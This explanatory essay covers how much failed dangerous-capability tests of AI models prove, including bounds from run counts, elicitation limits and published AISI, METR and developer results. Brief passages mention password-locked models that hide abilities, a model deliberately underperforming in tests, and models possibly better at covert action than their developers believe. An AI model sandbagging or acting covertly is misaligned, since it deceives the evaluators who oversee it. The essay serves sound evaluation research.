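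Testers can check their methods on models with a known hidden ability. METR suggests using "password-locked" models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If testers bring out the hidden ability without the password in 20 out of 20 such models, they can be 95% confident that their method fails on at most 14% of them. To apply this result to a real model, they must assume that its untapped abilities are as easy to bring out as deliberately hidden ones.

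A safety margin allows for improvements that the testers did not find. It makes more sense to apply the margin to the difficulty of the task than to the bound on the success rate, because a better setup can turn a task that a model never completes into one that it nearly always completes. If a model reliably fails at tasks that take a person two hours and the dangerous task takes 20, the margin is tenfold. But AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made the frontier time horizon seven times as long, so extra compute alone could use up most of that margin. The rest would have to cover better scaffolds, fine-tuning and everything else an attacker might try.

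METR's guidelines also tell testers to sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the model's instructions, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix would help on this task but might cause trouble on others, as when an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step.

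Testers must correct every spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, repairing the run and letting it continue, or counting it as a success. They try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks, but don't correct any that remain in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. If three of 100 failed runs had spurious causes and the testers count them as successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 2.95% to 7.6%.

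These rules would have caught the main problems with the original buffer-overflow test. METR requires at least written reasoning and a command line, and it counts ambiguous instructions as bugs. The rules are less useful when the model fails because it lacks a specialised tool that would take a lot of work to build, since METR classes that failure as real. Treating that failure as evidence of inability assumes that an attacker won't build the tool either.

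METR proposes that outsiders review the transcripts to guard against a careless or biased classification. The testers should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team should try to prove them wrong. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

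### Are upper bounds possible at all?

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests only set a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this holds in principle for any method that relies on a model's observed behaviour. They point out that testers have no way to recognise the best elicitation. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that fails at every part of a task might still pick up the missing skills while it works. Testers may also fail to think of the dangerous task. METR reached a similar conclusion after testing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reporting that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

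Staff at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, are less pessimistic. They agree that testers probably can't prove that no future elicitation will work. But they think testers could estimate a range for what a model could do with more elicitation effort, and restrict the model if the upper end of a 95% range crosses a danger threshold. For example, a team that had spent a million dollars and ten person-years on elicitation would predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much effort could achieve. Good predictions would require knowing how an agent's performance grows with the resources behind it, how quickly elicitation methods improve, and how far off earlier predictions were. The Apollo staff add that people will find a lack of successes reassuring whatever the testers say, so the testers should work out how much reassurance it justifies.

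The two sides are partly discussing different sets of configurations. Barnett and Thiergart ask about everything a model could do, including with methods nobody has invented, while the Apollo proposal concerns what an actor could do with a stated budget at a stated time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers who outperform every attacker could draw conclusions from their own failed attempts. The remaining disagreement is about whether gains from elicitation are regular enough to predict. AISI's curves suggest that gains from compute often are, at least in hacking and software work, but the effect of adding one sentence to Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt would have been much harder to predict.

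Such a prediction would require records of past evaluations in which a much better-funded team later retested the same model. Suppose there are 19 of these, each showing the gain in the length of tasks the second team got the model to complete. If the next evaluation is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that its gain will be larger than all of theirs is at most one in 20, so the largest past gain is a 95% upper estimate of the next one.

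Three things suggest that this estimate is too low. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, so the next model may not resemble the previous 19. The second teams will also have missed some improvements, so the recorded gains are lower bounds. And if a model deliberately underperforms, its trials are not reliable evidence of its capability, whatever method testers use to extend the result.

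Developers can also reduce the number of configurations that testers need to cover. A developer who offers a model only through its own service can limit the tokens spent on a task, restrict the available tools and refuse to fine-tune the model for customers. This works only if the limits hold and customers can't get round them by using several accounts. If someone publishes or steals the weights, the limits no longer apply, and failures recorded under them don't show what the new users could get the model to do.

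## How strong are the negative results that developers and evaluators publish?

AISI publishes enough detail about The Last Ones for readers to calculate what most of the failures rule out. In its April 2026 comparison, six models other than Claude Mythos Preview made a total of 40 runs with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none of those runs finished the attack.

| Models | Runs of up to 100 million tokens | 95% upper bound for each model | Chance of this record if the success rate were 30% |
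|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 each | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | none | none | – |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its runs. A model with that success rate would fail five straight runs about one time in six, so the failures of the four models in the second row do not show that those models were worse.

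AISI has more runs for the models in the last two rows, 10 or 15 each, but these only go up to 10 million tokens, and no model has finished the attack within that budget.

Together, the 40 full-budget failures give an upper bound of 7.2% on the six models' average success rate, weighted by each model's number of runs. That bound did not indicate how well the next model would perform.

The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts. This makes the failures more informative, because a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through the same network with defenders. It also makes the successes less informative, and AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

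### Did the newer version improve?

About a month later, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The exact two-sided 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 6.7% to 65.2% for the April version and 26.2% to 87.8% for the newer one, so a rate of 50% is compatible with both.

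If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time, so these counts alone do not establish an improvement. AISI would need about 31 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. Six successes against Opus 4.6's none is much stronger evidence of a difference, since that split would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

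The newer version finished Cooling Tower three times and the April version never did, which also suggests that the newer version was better. But AISI did not report in its April post how many attempts the April version made, so readers can't use its failure to calculate an upper bound on its success rate.

### What a tighter bound would cost

Ten failed runs leave a high upper bound on the model's success rate, but the price of tokens doesn't always prevent evaluators from running more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives approximate costs for one 100-million-token run. The next table shows these costs multiplied by the number of failed runs needed for each of two tighter bounds.

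| Model | One run | 59 runs (bound below 5%) | 299 runs (bound below 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $5,015 | $25,415 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $2,714 | $13,754 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $70 | $356 |

These figures use the model makers' advertised prices and exclude the cost of staff time and the computers that simulate the network. Still, the tokens needed to establish a bound below 1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost less than those for five runs of Opus 4.6.

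AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro ten runs each and reported their average progress, but not how many runs finished. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that this kind of record doesn't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

Anyone can download and retrain these two models, so a developer would need to rule out a very wide range of configurations. AISI did not tune its setup for them and says it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly.

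### Negative findings with and without counts

A few other published failures also include enough numbers for a calculation. The table covers results described earlier, all with no successes.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, hardest stage of the browser-flaw benchmark (2026) | 41 | at least 1 | 7.0% on average |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, online-shop network without help (2025) | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
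| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, network-hacking challenges (2025) | 4 | up to 30 | 9.5% for each task at best |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, milestones of "Implement paper" (2024) | 4 | 10 | 25.9% for each milestone |

The broadest claims in recent documents are harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind.

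Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2, and reaches the same conclusion in its 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Outside testers also publish negative conclusions, as Irregular does in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Published conclusion | Stated uncertainty | Why the statement gives no bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Does not cross CB-2 | None in the summary | The threshold is not a success rate |
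| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Falls short of CB-2 | "some uncertainty" | The threshold is not a success rate |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "no indication" of novel offensive cyber capabilities | None in the summary | No number of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | No successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" | None in the overall assessment | No number of targets or attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Could not complete Cooling Tower | May not reflect its skill at industrial attacks | No number of attempts |

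System cards contain scores from many individual tests, even when Anthropic's summary gives no counts. For CB-2, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on tasks that included designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells would package correctly. But no formula converts those scores into the chance that the model could replace a leading weapons expert.

Irregular's finding about GPT-6 Astra also needs a description of the targets. The same model got through AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The two results are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder or its setup gave the model fewer resources.

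### Too few trials for the claim

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML workshop, 2026) treats a claim that a model lacks a capability as a statistical test against a threshold success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. Their abstract doesn't specify the evaluations or the thresholds.

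The records above that include counts are also too small for a threshold below 5%, since none gives a bound that low. Whether a test is large enough depends on the threshold. For example, ten failures are enough for a threshold of 30% but too few for one of 20%. If a developer states no threshold, critics have to infer one from the policy claim, and they might choose different numbers.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate that a sequential test can use up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saving must be relative to a test with a fixed number of trials that allows some successes, because any valid test needs at least 299 trials to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%.

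For tests of several capabilities, they derive the Bonferroni correction and a less strict one named after Simes. With *m* capabilities, Simes's method sorts the *P* values and compares the smallest with 5%/*m*, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. If any *P* value meets its cutoff, the method by itself shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, so a developer who wants to show that all of them are needs more evidence.

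### High scores with reassuring conclusions

According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the developers behind several 2025 reports concluded that their models were not too dangerous even though the models did well on the tests. The developers did not explain this conclusion, and running more trials would not fix that problem.

OpenAI's o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they could not already do so. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been enough.

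Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The only results it shared in these areas were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman is less critical of the cybersecurity results, which were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous, although Google DeepMind gave no threshold for those either.

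How a developer counts attempts can also change the result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts, on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. It later gave models only one attempt. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of passing under the ten-try rule and a 10% chance with a single attempt.

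Some of this criticism still applies to Anthropic's reports in late 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which expert teams used the model to plan difficult research. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

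Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. He also doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance, because each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last.

The same risk exists when developers judge one model by comparing it with another. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2 partly because evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. Its conclusion about Opus 5.5 relies partly on the model sharing several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses. Such comparisons are reasonable if the judgement about the reference model is sound, but an error in that judgement carries over to every model that developers clear by comparison with it.

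### The case for the developers

Developers could reply that nobody should judge a release decision by the bound from one test. Anthropic says it draws on automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments, though it may skip the most laborious ones for a model that does not advance the frontier. Several kinds of evidence together can support a conclusion that none could support alone.

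The combined strength of several negative results depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there are three kinds of negative result, each four times as likely if the model is weak as if it is dangerous. If the three are independent, someone who starts with even odds should end up 98% sure that the model is weak. If one poor scaffold produced all three, they count as a single piece of evidence, and that person should be only 80% sure.

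Developers often decline to claim that a model is unable to do something. Duvenaud (2024), who had worked with a team at Anthropic, described the aim in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* as showing that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and called this "a really hard claim to support".

Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It therefore treats Opus 5 as if it does, and adds protections such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that whether the model actually passes the threshold matters less once those protections are in place.

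Such a "cannot rule out" finding is the right conclusion when the upper bound is above the threshold, and the case for release then doesn't have to rest on the model's failed trials. But the developer now has to show that the protections work, and the evidence for that is often a series of failed attempts to get around them. In the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the protections serious enough to get Anthropic's highest rating. Readers need to know how many people tried, for how long and with what methods, just as they would for a test of the model's abilities.

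Uncertainty can also change a developer's overall assessment. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims with terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and lists as a limitation that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes.

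The reply is weaker where Anthropic does claim that a model falls below a threshold. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says its internal measures "do not show" that AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

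As in an equivalence trial, an estimate of 1.9 can't show that the true figure is below 2 if its range reaches 3. METR's estimate was for an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz thinks the two models are similar enough that Anthropic has no grounds for confidence.

### What readers need to check a bound

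Anyone can calculate the simplest bound from the number of attempts and the number of successes. To judge what it applies to, and whether its assumptions are plausible, readers need more:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its safeguards | AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions |
| The tasks, and how testers chose them | A bound on the average does not cover each task or the easiest one |
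| Attempts planned and made at each task, and the rule for stopping | Testers might have continued until the result looked good |
| Successes, and how testers scored them | The scorer may miss some |
| Refusals, crashes and excluded runs | A run that broke down is not evidence of inability |
| Scaffold, tools, help and compute budget | Failures at 10 million tokens don't cover 100 million |
| Evidence that a capable model could succeed in this setup | Without it, the test may have no power |
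| The threshold, and when the developer set it | Readers need to know what the bound must stay below |

The threshold should specify who might use the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, says that dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model enables "a particular actor" to accomplish. The bound therefore has to cover the number of attempts, the tools and the budget available to that actor. The developer should also say which results would have changed its conclusion, as Stein-Perlman asks. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so readers also need to know which version the developer used to judge a model.

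For trials with people, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends stating effect sizes and confidence intervals, and using equivalence tests with limits set in advance instead of reporting "no significant difference". It also proposes that national AI safety institutes host a secure register where researchers can record their plans before collecting data, so that outsiders could check the plans without the details becoming public.

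The same paper warns that strict corrections for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks, and recommends giving both corrected and uncorrected *P* values. This warning applies to tests that look for harm. In a test that has to show safety, a strict correction raises the upper bound and makes safety harder to claim.

Some assumptions can't be checked from the counts, for example that the trials were independent or that the scaffold was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart argued in an earlier paper that evaluators should state and justify such assumptions as part of a safety case.

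Readers need the number of trials even when the model does succeed. Kaur shows that for any benchmark there is a rate of harmful outputs at which getting exactly one harmful output is equally likely under that rate and under half of it, so the result doesn't favour either. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, that rate is about 0.27%. If the higher of the two rates being compared is above 0.27%, a single harmful output is evidence for the lower one.

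A developer could state the core of a negative result in a few lines. It might report that a named version of the model failed all 60 planned attempts at The Last Ones and that no runs were left out. It would also describe the scaffold, give the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and say that another model had succeeded in the same setup. If the attempts are independent, readers can calculate a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the chance that one attempt succeeds. At that bound, someone who makes ten attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.
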